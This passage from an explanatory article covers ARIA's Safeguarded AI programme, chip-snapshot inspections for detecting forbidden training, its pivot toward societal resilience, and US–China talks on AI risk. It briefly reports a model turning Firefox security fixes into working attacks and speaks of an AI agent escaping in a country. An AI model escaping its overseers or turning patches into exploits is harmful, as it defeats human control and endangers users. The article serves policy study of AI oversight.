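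Rival countries would need inspections to check each other's compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to account for uranium and plutonium, but copies of an AI model are much easier to hide. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors could examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. His scheme was designed to detect forbidden training, but to enforce a gate on actions, inspectors would also have to find out whether a finished model was running without one.

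### From international consensus to resilience

ARIA originally hoped for international cooperation. In an early call for machine-learning teams, it wrote of fostering multilateral technical work and enabling "global deployment of Safeguarded AI workflows". By May 2026 Ammann had concluded that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She turned the programme towards societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

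Ammann doesn't explain why consensus has become less likely. The speed of AI progress may have contributed by leaving governments less time to negotiate. Dalrymple had told ARIA that this speed was his reason for changing direction in 2025.

A country can improve its resilience without other countries' agreement. A verified firewall on the British grid would resist an attack whether the attacker used a foreign AI service, a smuggled chip or an open model. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

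Installing software updates promptly may not be enough to protect against ungated AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received the updates that contained them. Software proven free of such flaws would avoid this problem, but only for the kinds of flaw the proof covers. Secure software also wouldn't stop an ungated AI system from helping someone make a dangerous biological virus.

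*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities published in July, puts verification in its part on trustworthy systems, which is separate from its parts on control and societal resilience. ARIA has also kept its work on proofs, but no longer relies on governments agreeing to require them.

Diplomacy between the United States and China since May gives little reason to revise Ammann's judgement. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

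Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions autonomously. This is the closest they have come to a gate on actions, but it relies on human judgement rather than proof. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

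The announcements up to late November contain no commitment to gatekeepers, shared certificates or inspections. The dialogue could still help if the two governments exchange convincing evidence of danger, because in ARIA's game both players must believe that ungated AI is very risky before they will restrain themselves. The incident channel is more immediately useful because it lets one government warn the other if an AI agent escapes in its country, although by then the agent will already have acted.
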